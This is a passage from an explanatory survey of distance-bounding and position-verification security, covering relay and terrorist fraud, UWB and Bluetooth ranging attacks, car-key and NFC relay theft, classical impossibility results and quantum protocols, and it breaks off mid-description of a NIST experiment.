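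Cremers and colleagues analysed 19 protocols and found 10 vulnerable, including all three versions of Brands and Chaum's. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol resisted the attack because its timed bits depend on the prover's own key. Older formal methods for checking such protocols could not have guaranteed their safety, since none covered every form of hijacking.

Some obvious repairs fail. Mixing the prover's identity into each reply with ⊕ is weak when two identities differ in only k bits, because the attacker can guess those bits and overpower them by radio, which works with probability (1/2)ᵏ. Encrypting the commitment and the signature does not help either, because the attacker can pose as a verifier to the honest device and as a prover to the real verifier, pass the commitment along, and let the honest device's timed replies reach the real verifier directly.

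Including the prover's identity in the commitment is one repair that works. An attacker does not learn the honest device's bits until the timed rounds are over, so it cannot commit to them under its own name. This adds no messages or cryptographic operations. However, Cremers and colleagues warn that any distance-bounding protocol, including Hancke and Kuhn's, may become vulnerable if honest devices nearby run a different protocol with compatible timed rounds.

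### A correct measurement of the wrong device

Terrorist fraud works even when the clock measures distance accurately. Suppose the owner of a Hancke–Kuhn card is in another city and an accomplice is standing at the reader. The accomplice forwards the reader's nonce to the owner, who computes both rows of bits and sends them back. The reader allows several milliseconds for this step, which is long enough for the bits to come from hundreds of kilometres away. The accomplice can then answer every challenge correctly and on time. The timing shows only that something within a few metres knew the answers, but the reader accepts it as the owner's card. A more precise clock wouldn't prevent this, because it would still be measuring the distance to the accomplice.

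Afterwards the accomplice has two rows of used bits, which reveal nothing useful about the key, so it can't impersonate the owner again without the owner's help. Brelurut and colleagues found new attacks of this kind on 11 published protocols.

The standard remedy is to make this help expose the prover's private key. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* does this by linking the key to the bits used in the timed rounds. In the simplest form, the second row is the first row ⊕ the key, so an accomplice who receives both rows can XOR them to recover the key. If the prover instead withholds one of the two answers in every round, the accomplice has to guess whenever the verifier asks for the missing one, and its chance of passing all n rounds falls to (3/4)ⁿ.

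But putting the key in the replies creates a new weakness. An outsider can flip a single challenge on its way to an honest card and let everything else through unchanged. The card then returns a bit from the wrong row. If the verifier accepts the run, the two rows agree at that position, so that bit of the key is 0; if it rejects, the bit is 1. The outsider learns the whole key by repeating this at each position.

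Ioana Boureanu, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa and Serge Vaudenay designed a protocol called SKI in 2013 to resist all these frauds and proved its security. For each round, the verifier chooses two random bits, a and b, and sends them encrypted to the prover before the clock starts. The correct replies to the three possible challenges are a, b, and a ⊕ b ⊕ s, where s depends on the key. An outsider who swaps one challenge for another can compare only two of these replies, which reveals nothing about s. An accomplice who has all three can work out s. The verifier forms s from a new combination of key bits in each run, so a prover who repeatedly helps an accomplice eventually reveals the whole key. A trapdoor in the pseudorandom function no longer helps the prover, because the verifier picks a and b itself.

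The odds per round follow from the design:

- An outsider who questions the prover early guesses the right challenge a third of the time and otherwise has to guess the reply, so it succeeds with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.
- A distant prover who replies early can send whichever bit is correct for most of the three challenges. All three replies agree a quarter of the time and two agree otherwise, so it succeeds with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4.
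- An accomplice with two of the three replies succeeds with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

With 20 rounds, the accomplice would succeed about once in 38 attempts without learning anything about the key, so SKI needs many more rounds. Radio noise raises the number further, because the verifier has to accept some wrong bits. With 5% of bits wrong, the early provably secure protocols needed 181 rounds to reach a level of security that a later design reached with 54.

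None of this helps if the owner is willing to give away the key. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* places terrorist fraud between mafia fraud and outright disclosure of the key, and counts help as terrorist fraud only if it gives the accomplice no lasting ability to log in. Cremers and colleagues say an owner might refuse to hand over the key because the accomplice could impersonate the owner later or because the key could serve as evidence of the fraud. Neither reason matters much to an owner who controls both the distant device and the nearby one.

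A manufacturer can try to lock the key in hardware so that the owner cannot copy it, and proposals for AI chips depend on this working. Removing the secret does not solve the problem either, as Chandran and colleagues' impossibility proof shows.

### Who reports the processing time

Most commercial products use two-way ranging instead of single-bit exchanges. One device sends a message, and the other replies after a delay and reports how long it waited. The first device subtracts the reported delay from the round-trip time before calculating the distance. The reply can take a millisecond or more without hurting accuracy, as long as the report is true.

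A dishonest device can overstate its reply time, and each tenth of a microsecond it adds makes it appear 15 metres closer. Ranging of this type therefore can't detect distance fraud, and its designers mostly don't claim that it can. *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues, 2023) describes two trusted devices with an attacker between them, and *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) likewise assumes that both parties are honest. That assumption suits a car and its key, because the owner has no wish to cheat the car, but it would not suit an inspector checking someone else's device.

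### Making a radio signal seem early

Even with two honest devices, the receiver has to decide when a signal arrived. A radio channel with bandwidth B resolves distances to roughly c/B. According to Hancke and Kuhn, the contactless cards of 2005 used about 300 kilohertz of bandwidth, which gives a resolution of around a kilometre. They therefore recommended ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses. Modern ultra-wideband chips use about 500 megahertz of bandwidth and pulses of about 2 nanoseconds.

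An early ultra-wideband standard, IEEE 802.15.4a, started each message with a fixed pattern. An attacker who knew the pattern could send it early and appear closer. Its successor, 802.15.4z, added a sequence of pulses that both devices generate from a shared key and that nobody else can predict. An attacker who waits to read each pulse before copying it could shorten the measured distance by less than 60 centimetres.

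In *Ghost Peak* (2021), Leu, Camurati and colleagues nevertheless made iPhones measure a distance of zero to a device 12 metres away. In the common version of the standard, devices send many pulses close together, each too weak for the receiver to read on its own. Most receivers therefore slide a copy of the expected sequence along the incoming signal and look for the delay at which the two match best. A wall or a body can weaken the direct signal so much that a reflection gives the best match, so the receiver also looks for a smaller, earlier peak in the match and treats it as the true arrival.

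The attackers' device transmitted random pulses on top of the genuine ones. Occasionally, these slightly resembled the expected sequence at an earlier moment, and the receiver registered them as a faint direct signal. The genuine signal still travelled at the speed of light, but the receiver recorded its arrival too early.

The attack used $65 of equipment and needed no keys. It succeeded in 2% to 4% of measurements, but the attackers could not control how much shorter the measured distance became. Leu and colleagues compare this success rate with designers' usual targets for false acceptance, about one in a million for gates and one in 280 trillion for mobile payments. One of Apple's software frameworks discards any reading that differs by more than a metre from the median of the last 11, which would catch many of these jumps. But it did not apply this filter when the iPhone measured its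 distance to another company's device.

In their reply, Luo and colleagues, who work at Apple, accept that the type of receiver studied until then was insecure, but they blame the receiver and not the standard. They define a secure receiver as one that has at most a chosen small probability of accepting an arrival time that is too early, whatever the attacker transmits, as long as the attacker cannot know a pulse before the sender transmits it. They then design a receiver and prove that it meets this definition. The proof covers only that design, and the standard does not say how a receiver must pick the arrival time. Leu and colleagues found that the makers of the chips they tested kept their methods secret, so a buyer could not tell from the standard alone whether a product was safe.

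The standard has another mode, with stronger pulses more than 250 nanoseconds apart. A receiver can read these pulses individually, which makes security much easier to show. But when Luo and colleagues wrote their paper, the FiRa Consortium, an industry group, certified ultra-wideband products only for the mode with closely spaced pulses.

The aims of the next standard, 802.15.4ab, include more accurate and reliable "high-integrity ranging", according to IEEE's *Task Group 4ab (TG4ab)*. In 2025, IEEE expected to submit the standard for final approval in December 2026. The FiRa Consortium (2025) has already begun adding the standard's features to the industry specifications.

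Bluetooth has less bandwidth. Its new ranging system, Channel Sounding, uses signals about 2 megahertz wide, which change slowly enough for an attacker to exploit their shape. In *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions*, Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026) pass the signal x(t) through a filter that adds a multiple of its slope. The result, x(t) + Δt·x′(t), is close to x(t + Δt), the signal a moment later. The same effect made the Princeton pulse seem to leave its caesium gas before entering it. No information arrives early, but Bluetooth receivers measure arrival time from a peak, which the filter shifts earlier.

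In simulations, the attack shortened the measured distance by up to 18 metres, and the security checks in the Bluetooth specification had difficulty detecting it. Anliker and colleagues also built a working filter from ordinary components. The filter treats every symbol alike and works regardless of what the signal contains, whereas earlier attacks required recognising each symbol partway through and reacting before it ended.

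Secure Wi-Fi ranging also has long symbols, but makes them hard to predict. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* finds in simulations that an attacker who can predict even a short segment of the signal can substantially shorten the measured distance. The attack should leave traces of interference, but few practical methods can detect them reliably.

### Car keys and payment cards

Timing a key's reply protects keyless cars against ordinary relays, but the method has spread slowly. Thieves often relay the signal of a key inside the owner's house, and older cars check only that the key answers correctly. Autorevue's *Keyless Go* (2026) reports on ten years of tests by ADAC, the German automobile club, which has tried this attack on 850 cars. Cars that use ultra-wideband to measure the key's distance did not respond to ADAC's relay. Jaguar Land Rover introduced such cars in 2018, and Volkswagen followed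 in 2019.

About 70% of the tested cars now have better protection, according to Autorevue. ADAC found no protection in any model it tested from 17 brands, including Tesla, Honda, Fiat and BYD. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* (2026) reports that only about 15% of more than 800 cars in the same series of tests were adequately protected. The figures may differ because they are based on different standards. For example, some manufacturers use a motion sensor that switches the key off after it has been still for a while. ADAC considers this weaker than measuring distance, because a thief can act before the key switches off.

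Help Net Security reports that 59% of the passenger cars stolen in the Netherlands in 2025 had keyless entry, but this figure does not show how many of the thieves used a relay. ADAC's tests used relays, which only forward the signal, so they do not show how ultra-wideband cars would fare against an attack like Ghost Peak, which tries to make the receiver misjudge when the signal arrived.

In attacks on payment cards, criminals have used the victim's own phone as half of the relay. In October 2026, Dutch police arrested two people suspected of stealing more than $400,000 this way. Callers persuaded victims to install an app and use it to scan their bank cards over near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio in contactless cards and phones (Arghire, 2026, *Dutch Police Arrest Two Over NFC Relay Attacks*). *WindRelay Malware Pairs With SpyNote RAT in Live-Call Scam* (Mascellino, 2026)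 reports malware that allowed a fraudster to exploit a victim's card during a phone call. NFC-based attacks on Android phones rose by 188% in 2026, according to *Los ataques NFC crecen un 188% en 2026* (Europa Press, 2026), though some of these may not have been relays.

Mastercard's specification for contactless payments has for some years included an optional timed exchange between card and terminal, measured in tenths of a millisecond. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in a tenth of a millisecond, so this check cannot catch a thief who relays a card's signals from the back of a queue. A relay over the internet usually adds tens of milliseconds, which the check could detect. Where such frauds succeed, the terminal presumably did not run a timing check or allowed too long for the reply.

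## Location without a secret: why colluding devices defeat every classical scheme

Every check so far has needed a key to show which device replied, and an owner can give a key away. In 2009 Chandran and colleagues asked whether being in a particular place could serve as the credential instead. People already trust some strangers on this basis. A bank customer, for example, discusses an account with a teller because the teller is standing behind the counter. The digital equivalent would be a message from the Pentagon that only someone inside a US base in South Korea could read. An enemy who broke into the base's computers might steal a key, but would still be unable to read the message from outside the base.

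The answer is no for every classical protocol, meaning one that sends only ordinary, non-quantum messages, if several dishonest devices cooperate.

### Why one dishonest device fails and two succeed

A single timed reply places a device within a circle around the verifier, so checking a position takes several verifiers. *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) uses at least three. Each verifier bounds its distance to the device, and a central computer finds the point that best fits the bounds. It accepts this point if every bound agrees with it, within the expected error, and the point lies inside a triangle of verifiers. A device in the triangle that claims to be somewhere else in the triangle has to look closer to at least one of these verifiers than it is, which distance bounding prevents.

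Suppose two verifiers are on a line, one at 0 kilometres and the other at 900, and a device at 150 claims to be at 300. It can look farther from the left verifier by delaying its reply, but it can't look closer to the right one. A second device at 450 kilometres can answer the right verifier instead, because it is closer to that verifier than the claimed point is and also only has to delay its reply. If the protocol uses keys, both devices need the same key, which is possible if users can access the keys in their own devices, as Čapkun and Hubaux assume.

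Chandran and colleagues' theorem shows that the verifiers can't prevent this by asking a question that needs both challenges, even if they time the challenges to meet at the claimed point so that only a device there has both early enough.

### The attack in numbers

The verifiers are still at 0 and 900 kilometres, and the claimed point is still at 300. Light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the right verifier sends its challenge y at 0 milliseconds and the left verifier sends x at 1 millisecond. Both challenges reach the claimed point at 2 milliseconds. The correct reply is f(x, y), where f is any public function, and computing it takes no time. The colluders are at 150 and 450 kilometres.

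| Time | With an honest device at 300 km | With colluders at 150 km and 450 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 ms | x and y are still on their way | The left colluder copies x and the right one copies y; each sends its copy to the other |
| 2 ms | The device receives x and y and sends f(x, y) both ways | The copies cross at 300 km |
| 2.5 ms | The replies pass 150 km and 450 km | Each colluder now has both x and y, and sends f(x, y) to the verifier on its own side |
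| 3 ms | The left verifier receives f(x, y) | The left verifier receives f(x, y) |
| 4 ms | The right verifier receives f(x, y) | The right verifier receives f(x, y) |

The times match exactly, whatever the distances. An honest reply to the left verifier would leave the claimed point just as y passes it, going the same way at the same speed. So y reaches the left colluder just when the honest reply would have passed. If the honest device needs time to compute f, the colluders get the same amount of time.

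The general proof covers three dimensions, any number of verifiers and any number of messages. The colluders sit on a sphere centred on the claimed point and small enough to contain no verifier, with one colluder wherever a straight line from a verifier to the point enters the sphere. Light takes time α to travel from the sphere's surface to its centre. When a colluder receives a message from its verifier, it sends a copy to each of the other colluders, holding each copy for 2α minus the time light takes to reach the recipient. This holding time is never negative, because no two points on a sphere are farther apart than its diameter, which light crosses in 2α. With a radius of 3 kilometres, for example, 2α is 20 microseconds. Light takes about 13 microseconds to travel between two colluders 4 kilometres apart, so the sender holds the message for the remaining 7 microseconds.

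Every colluder, including the one that first received the message, therefore starts to use it 2α after it reached the sphere, which is α later than an honest device at the centre would have received it. The colluders all run the honest device's program α late, but each is α closer to its own verifier, so the replies arrive on time. The replies never contradict each other, because the colluders run the same program on the same messages. If the program makes random choices, the colluders can agree on the random numbers beforehand. Liu, Liu and Qian (2021), in *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification*, point out that the impossibility extends to any scheme in which the honest device is classical.

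### What the colluders need

The colluders must be able to copy messages, since each one keeps a copy and sends another. They must surround the claimed point, which requires knowing where the verifiers are. They must also know everything the honest device knows so that they can run its program.

The attack needs at most one colluder per verifier, so each added verifier forces the attackers to add at most one device. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a limit on the number of devices, because wireless devices are cheap and small (*Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*). Guards around the claimed point don't help much either. The proof works for any sphere that contains no verifier, so the guards would have to keep strangers away almost as far out as the nearest verifier.

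The colluders also need a fast link between them, which is a more practical obstacle. In the example, ordinary glass fibre would take 1.5 milliseconds to carry the copies instead of 1, so the replies would be half a millisecond late. But if the colluders move to 3 kilometres either side of the claimed point, fibre delays the replies by only 10 microseconds. A verifier that allows any time for computing may well not detect that delay.

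Making the calculation harder doesn't help, because the colluders only have to solve what the honest device solves. If computing the reply took a supercomputer, they would need one supercomputer per verifier. The theorem holds even if the verifiers have unlimited computing power and the colluders do not. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026), which is motivated by checking that data stays where regulations require, still gives a limit on the adversary's storage or retrieval as the only exception for purely classical schemes.

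No signal in this attack travels faster than light. The timing in the example proves that there was either a device at 300 kilometres or at least one on each side of it, between the verifiers. Concluding that there was a device at 300 kilometres requires assuming that only one device was replying, because the limit on signal speed doesn't restrict how many devices send signals. The timing still confines the colluders to some extent, and *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (2026) maps the region around a target from which they can fake a reply.

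### Hidden and moving verifiers

Colluders can't place themselves between the verifiers and the claimed position if they don't know where the verifiers are. Čapkun, Rasmussen and colleagues proposed schemes based on this in *Secure Location Verification with Hidden and Mobile Base Stations*. In one, the device sends a radio message and an ultrasound message at the same time. A hidden station, which listens but never transmits, calculates its distance to the device from the gap between the two arrivals and checks whether that distance fits the claimed position. A cheat who doesn't know where the station is can't choose a gap that matches the false position.

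Two mathematics students, Helbing and Kuipers (2014), in *Position-Based Cryptography*, calculate the chance of getting it right by luck. If the station is at a random place in a sphere of radius R, the cheat is near the centre, the forged gap suits a station at distance d, and the station tolerates an error of Δ, the chance is

(6d²Δ + 2Δ³)/R³.

For R = 100 metres, d = 50 metres and Δ = 1 metre, that is 1.5% for each hidden station.

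However, Chandran and colleagues found that cheats can locate the hidden station if they learn whether each claim succeeded. A device makes a true claim about its own position but beams it towards only half of the possible directions. Whether the verifiers accept the claim shows which half contains the station. Ten attempts narrow a full circle to a strip about 60 centimetres wide at 100 metres, and the station is where strips from different places cross. Limiting each device to a few attempts fails if colluders pool theirs, while a limit on all devices together lets a cheat lock out honest users. An inspector might be able to keep the results private, but a system that controls a door cannot, because cheats can see whether the door opens.

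Moving the verifier doesn't restore security either. Colluders can form a ring around the claimed point, each covering the directions on its side. The verifier has to tolerate some error, so a colluder only needs to be roughly on the line between the verifier and the claimed point. By Helbing and Kuipers's formulas, 24 transmitters on a ring of radius 100 metres would fool a verifier that moves at random within a kilometre and tolerates an error of 1 metre about 91% of the time.

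### Challenges too large to store

Chandran and colleagues instead proposed sending more data than the colluders can copy. On a line, the left verifier broadcasts a very long random string X, and the right verifier sends a short key K that specifies which bits of X to return. X and K reach the claimed point at the same time. An honest device there reads the requested bits as X passes and sends them to the left verifier, which already knows the answer because the verifiers agreed on K in advance.

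A colluder on the left receives X before K, so it has to store X or lose it. A colluder on the right receives K early, but X reaches it too late for it to get an answer back to the left verifier in time. The reply can therefore depend only on K and on what the colluders on the left stored. If they stored half the bits, they have each requested bit half the time and otherwise guess, so they get each bit right with probability 3/4. Their chance of getting 100 requested bits all right is about one in three trillion. The proof also covers cleverer ways of compressing X, and any number of colluders with unlimited computing power, as long as they store less than the limit in total.

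That limit includes whatever the colluders send each other, because otherwise two of them could store X by reflecting it back and forth.

It is doubtful whether any such limit exists in practice. Chandran and colleagues thought it plausible, since the data goes by at high speed and the verifiers can broadcast on several frequencies at once. A year later, three of the four, writing with two new co-authors, called it "a very strong assumption" in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Chandran, Fehr and colleagues, 2010). They reasoned that verifiers may find it difficult to broadcast such large bursts and, more importantly, to limit what adversaries retrieve. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in a paper of the same title, also find the setting "relatively hard to justify in practice".

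A verifier that broadcast a terabit per second for one second, far more than an ordinary radio link can carry, would send 125 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. The colluders can also divide the frequencies among many receivers, so the verifiers have to send more than all the receivers together can record, without being able to inspect any of them.

### A further limit on joint calculations

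In three dimensions, Chandran and colleagues' proof needs more than a limit on storage. Their protocol uses four verifiers, one of which sends a short key while the others send long strings. The device uses the key to extract a second key from one string, uses that to extract a third from the next, and returns the last key in the chain. As Brody and colleagues point out, the proof also assumes that a colluder who receives several strings at once can process each one separately but cannot compute anything that combines them, which is an odd restriction to place on a computer.

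In a two-dimensional example, three verifiers at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 600 kilometres each send a long string at the same moment. An honest device's reply from the centre would reach the corners after 2.31 milliseconds. But two of the strings meet at the midpoint of each side after 1 millisecond. A colluder there can reduce the pair to a short digest and send it to the two nearest corners, where it arrives at 2 milliseconds. By then, a colluder at each corner has also received the strings from the other two corners and can make the third digest. If the three digests are enough to work out the answer, the colluders succeed with 0.3 milliseconds to spare.

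The verifiers therefore need a function whose answer nobody can work out from short digests, each made without one of the strings. Ideally, an honest device with all the strings could still compute it by reading only a few bits. Brody and colleagues show that proving a function has both properties would solve a then long-standing open problem in communication complexity, the study of how much separate parties must communicate to compute a joint result.

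They offer two ways around the problem, each with a drawback. In the first, one verifier sends a long string and the others send short ones. The device feeds the short strings into a hash function, whose output determines which bits of the long string to return. The proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. The second method avoids this assumption by having the device multiply long strings together entry by entry and add up the products. The arithmetic is simple, but the device has to read every string in full. Both methods still depend on the limit on storage.

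### A secret that only the located device holds

The remaining option is to give the device something the colluders don't know. Kent (2010), in *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data*, considers a tag whose position its owner wants to check from a distance. Kent lets the tag and the verifiers share a random key that no adversary can read, whereas earlier work on tagging had assumed that an adversary could look inside the tag.

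The tag divides its key into blocks of four bits. For each query, one bit a arrives from the left and one bit b from the right, at the same moment. The tag selects bit number 2a + b of the next block, counting from 0, and immediately sends it in both directions. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0, it sends bit 2. It never releases the other three bits in the block.

If someone switches the tag off, the colluders have to guess each reply, and their chance of passing 20 queries is about one in a million. If someone moves the tag instead, one of the two bits reaches it too late. The colluders can supply a guess in place of the late bit, which gets them through 3/4 of queries, the same odds as for an outsider who questions Hancke and Kuhn's card early. Their chance of passing 100 queries is then about one in three trillion.

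Each query uses up four bits of key, so a classical tag eventually runs out of key. A gigabyte would last 20 million checks of 100 queries each, which is plenty for most purposes. Kent adds quantum key distribution, which generates fresh shared keys by exchanging quantum signals, so the checks can go on indefinitely.

A secure channel alone would not be enough. The tag could read its position from GPS and send it encrypted, but an adversary who controls the surroundings can fake the satellite signals. According to Čapkun and Hubaux, a simulator that could do this rented for $1,000 a month in 2006.

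Kent's scheme puts a secret key in the device, so position is no longer the only credential, and Buhrman and colleagues therefore treat it as a different model. The scheme locates the key, which is enough if a company tags its own cargo to catch thieves. But if the suspect owns the tag and can copy its key into several devices, those devices hold all the information the honest one does, and the colluders' attack works again. Chandran and colleagues mention that the verifiers could avoid this by giving every prover tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone, but the location claim is then only as strong as the hardware.

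## Quantum position verification: challenges that cannot be copied

In the classical attack, each colluder keeps a copy of the message it intercepts and sends another to its partner, which is impossible if the message is an unknown quantum state. Adrian Kent considered location checks based on quantum messages as early as 2002, according to Buhrman and colleagues, and several groups have since proposed protocols and built early versions. These checks stop colluders who share no entanglement, but colluders with enough entanglement can defeat any protocol that runs on real clocks. A quantum check is therefore only as convincing as the claim that the colluders' resources are limited.

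### Four states and no copies

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. The polarisation of a single photon can serve as a qubit, with horizontal for |0⟩ and vertical for |1⟩. The two diagonal polarisations are equal combinations of these: |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Physicists call these four states the BB84 states, after a method for sharing secret keys that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984.

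A sender can encode a bit in a photon using either the upright basis, where |0⟩ means 0 and |1⟩ means 1, or the diagonal basis, where |+⟩ means 0 and |−⟩ means 1. A receiver who knows the basis can measure in it and read the bit with certainty. A receiver who measures in the wrong basis gets 0 or 1 at random, and the measurement leaves the photon in the state that matches the result, so measuring it again cannot recover the original bit.

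A machine that could copy any qubit would get round this, but no such machine can exist. Suppose a machine turned |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, it would turn |+⟩ into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which is an entangled pair rather than two copies of |+⟩. The general result is called the no-cloning theorem.

### The basic protocol

Two verifiers are at 0 and 900 kilometres on the same line as before, and a device claims to be at 300. The left verifier encodes a random bit in a qubit, using a random basis, and sends the qubit. The right verifier sends the basis as an ordinary bit. They time the messages to meet at the claimed point at 2 milliseconds. An honest device measures the qubit in the stated basis and immediately sends the resulting bit to both verifiers. In three dimensions there are four verifiers. One sends the qubit and the others each send a random bit.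 The device combines these bits with ⊕ to get the basis.

The left colluder, at 150 kilometres, intercepts the qubit, and the right colluder, at 450 kilometres, intercepts the basis, both at 1.5 milliseconds. Each has to answer its own verifier at 2.5 milliseconds, and a message between them takes 1 millisecond, so they have time for only one exchange. If the left colluder keeps the qubit until it learns the basis, it can answer the left verifier on time, but the right colluder won't learn the bit until 3.5 milliseconds. If the left colluder forwards the qubit instead, only the right colluder can answer on time.

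The colluders can compromise by measuring immediately at 22.5 degrees, halfway between |0⟩ and |+⟩, the two states that stand for the bit 0. Each state is 22.5 degrees from the measurement angle, so the result is right with probability cos²(22.5°), or 85.4%, whatever the basis. The left colluder sends the result to its partner, and both give it as their answer.

Buhrman and colleagues proved that colluders without entanglement have at most an 89% chance of passing a one-qubit challenge. *A Monogamy-of-Entanglement Game With Applications to Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Tomamichel, Fehr and colleagues, 2012) showed that their best possible chance is 85.4%. It also showed that the chances multiply when the verifiers send many qubits at once, so with 100 qubits the colluders' chance is about one in 7.5 million.

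The proof uses the fact that a qubit can be fully entangled with only one other. Suppose the left verifier makes an entangled pair, sends one half and measures the other half later. The prover cannot distinguish this from the original protocol. For both colluders to be sure of the verifier's result in either basis, each would have to hold a qubit fully entangled with the verifier's, which is impossible.

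Real equipment makes errors, so verifiers have to accept some wrong bits. They can't accept as many as 14.6%, because colluders who measure at the halfway angle get no more than that wrong on average. Until November 2026, security proofs covered error rates only up to about 3.7%. Escolà-Farràs and Speelman (2026), in *Sharp error tolerance of the monogamy-of-entanglement game*, proved that any rate below 14.64% is safe, using an idea that came mainly from ChatGPT. Salman Beigi and Marco Tomamichel had independently posted a proof of the same threshold two days earlier. By the new formula, verifiers who tolerate 5% errors need about 300 qubits to keep the colluders' chance of passing below one in a million.

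### One shared pair is enough

Entanglement lets the colluders pass every time. They use teleportation, a procedure that moves an unknown quantum state onto a distant particle with the help of an entangled pair and an ordinary message. Suppose they shared one pair in advance:

1. At 1.5 milliseconds, the left colluder measures the intercepted qubit together with its half of the pair. There are four possible outcomes, all equally likely. The right colluder's half now carries the state of the original qubit, except for a change that depends on the outcome.
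2. The right colluder has just intercepted the basis, so it immediately measures its half in that basis. It gets a bit but doesn't yet know whether the change has flipped it.
3. The left colluder sends the outcome to its partner, which sends back the basis and the measured bit.
4. At 2.5 milliseconds, both colluders know everything they need to work out the original bit, and both answer on time.

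The attack works because none of the possible changes does anything worse than flip a bit:

| Change to the right colluder's half | Bit measured in the upright basis | Bit measured in the diagonal basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct |
| \|0⟩ and \|1⟩ swap | Flipped | Correct |
| \|+⟩ and \|−⟩ swap | Correct | Flipped |
| Both swaps | Flipped | Flipped |

No information outruns light here. Until the outcome arrives, the right colluder's bit is as likely to be wrong as right.

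A security proof can easily omit this attack by accident. In 2010, Chandran and several co-authors published a quantum protocol with a security proof. Buhrman and colleagues, including some of the same people, later pointed out that the proof had implicitly assumed colluders without entanglement, and that Kent and two co-authors had shown the protocol to be insecure without this assumption. Sending more qubits doesn't help much, since the colluders need only one entangled pair for each qubit the honest device handles.

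### An attack on every protocol

A protocol designer could ask the honest device to perform a more complicated operation than measuring in one of two bases. The colluder on the right would then perform that operation on a qubit that teleportation had already changed, and simple flips afterwards would no longer repair the result. Buhrman and colleagues built on work by the physicist Lev Vaidman to show that colluders can still succeed.

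Suppose that the left colluder intercepts n qubits and an ordinary message x, the right colluder intercepts an ordinary message y, and the honest device's operation depends on both messages. The colluders share many bundles of n entangled pairs, one bundle for each possible value of x:

1. The left colluder teleports the qubits through the bundle that belongs to the x it received.
2. The right colluder doesn't know x, so it works on every bundle. On each one it performs the operation that would be right for that value of x, and then teleports the result back.
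3. The left colluder looks only at the result for the actual x. With probability 1/4ⁿ, the teleportation in step 1 caused no change. The result is then correct, apart from flips that the colluders can undo later.
4. Otherwise the result is wrong in a way that depends on what each of them knows. Repairing it is a task of the same kind, with more possibilities to cover, so they start again with new bundles.

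The attackers do all of this without waiting for messages. They repeat the steps until failure is as unlikely as they wish, then exchange their measurement outcomes once, undo the flips and answer on time. The attack also works on protocols with several rounds.

The colluders' attack requires a number of entangled pairs that grows doubly exponentially with the number of qubits. Beigi and König (2011), in *Simplified instantaneous non-local quantum computation with applications to position-based cryptography*, reduced this to a single exponential by using a version of teleportation in which the state arrives unchanged on one of many particles, and only the sender knows which. The receiver can immediately perform the operation on all of them, then discard the others when the sender's message identifies the right one.

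For n qubits on each side, Beigi and König's attack takes on the order of n·2⁸ⁿ entangled pairs. Leaving out a constant factor, that is 256 pairs for one qubit on each side and more than 5 trillion for five. Needing that many pairs would make an attack impractical, but the basic protocol can be broken with just one pair per qubit, so each protocol needs its own proof that no attack can succeed with few pairs. Beigi and König could prove only that some tasks need an amount of entanglement proportional to n. How much entanglement such attacks require is still largely an open question, according to *Lower bounds on non-local computation from controllable correlation* (2026).

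### A basis that depends on two long strings

In the one-pair attack, the right colluder knows the basis as soon as it intercepts the right verifier's message. Verifiers can prevent this by splitting the information that determines the basis. The left verifier sends the qubit and a string x of n random bits, and the right verifier sends another string y of n bits. A public function f turns the two strings into one bit, f(x, y), which gives the basis. Neither colluder can work out the basis until they exchange messages.

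Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman (2021), in *A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks*, proved that this helps even though the honest device still handles only one qubit. They first showed that the colluders must in effect settle on a basis before they hear from each other. They then counted the possible strategies. If each colluder holds at most n/2 − 5 qubits, these strategies give far fewer ways to choose a basis from x and y than there are possible functions f. For almost every f, any strategy therefore goes wrong on at least a quarter of the string pairs, and on those pairs the verifiers have a fixed chance of catching the colluders. By repeating the protocol, the verifiers can make the chance of escape as small as they like.

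The strings are ordinary data and easy to send, whereas qubits are hard to store. Only the strings have to travel at the speed of light, so the qubit can travel slowly through ordinary fibre, as long as it arrives before them. In a variant, the honest device sends the qubit on to the left or right verifier, depending on f(x, y), instead of measuring it. A movable mirror would be enough for this.

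The main difficulty is storing the function f, because the proof requires it to be truly random. In general, this means keeping a table with an entry for every pair of strings. For 20-bit strings, the table takes 137 gigabytes, and the proof covers colluders with up to 5 qubits each. For 30-bit strings, the table takes 144 petabytes, and the proof covers colluders with up to 10 qubits each.

Functions that are easy to compute have much weaker guarantees. For the inner product, which multiplies two n-bit strings bit by bit and checks whether the sum is odd, Bluhm and colleagues prove security only against colluders with at most log₂(n)/2 − 5 qubits each. The proof requires 4,096-bit strings to rule out attacks with one qubit per colluder, and strings of about a billion bits to rule out attacks with ten. A real attack may need far more qubits than the proof guarantees. Researchers suspect that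 some easily computed function would defeat even colluders with enormous amounts of entanglement (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026, *Private proofs of when and where*), but nobody has proved it.

### An experiment at NIST

Experiments have only recently begun to catch up with the theory. A group in Leiden demonstrated the basic principles with single photons in 2025. A group led by Guan-Jie Fan-Yuan used weak laser pulses, 20-bit strings and random functions, with spools of fibre to simulate distance. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* describes what its authors call the first complete demonstration, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Boulder, Colorado.

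The NIST team placed two verifier stations 195.1 metres apart, with the prover between them, 92.8 metres from verifier B. Instead of BB84 states they used a Bell test, so the verifiers don't have to trust the photon source or the measuring equipment. In each trial:

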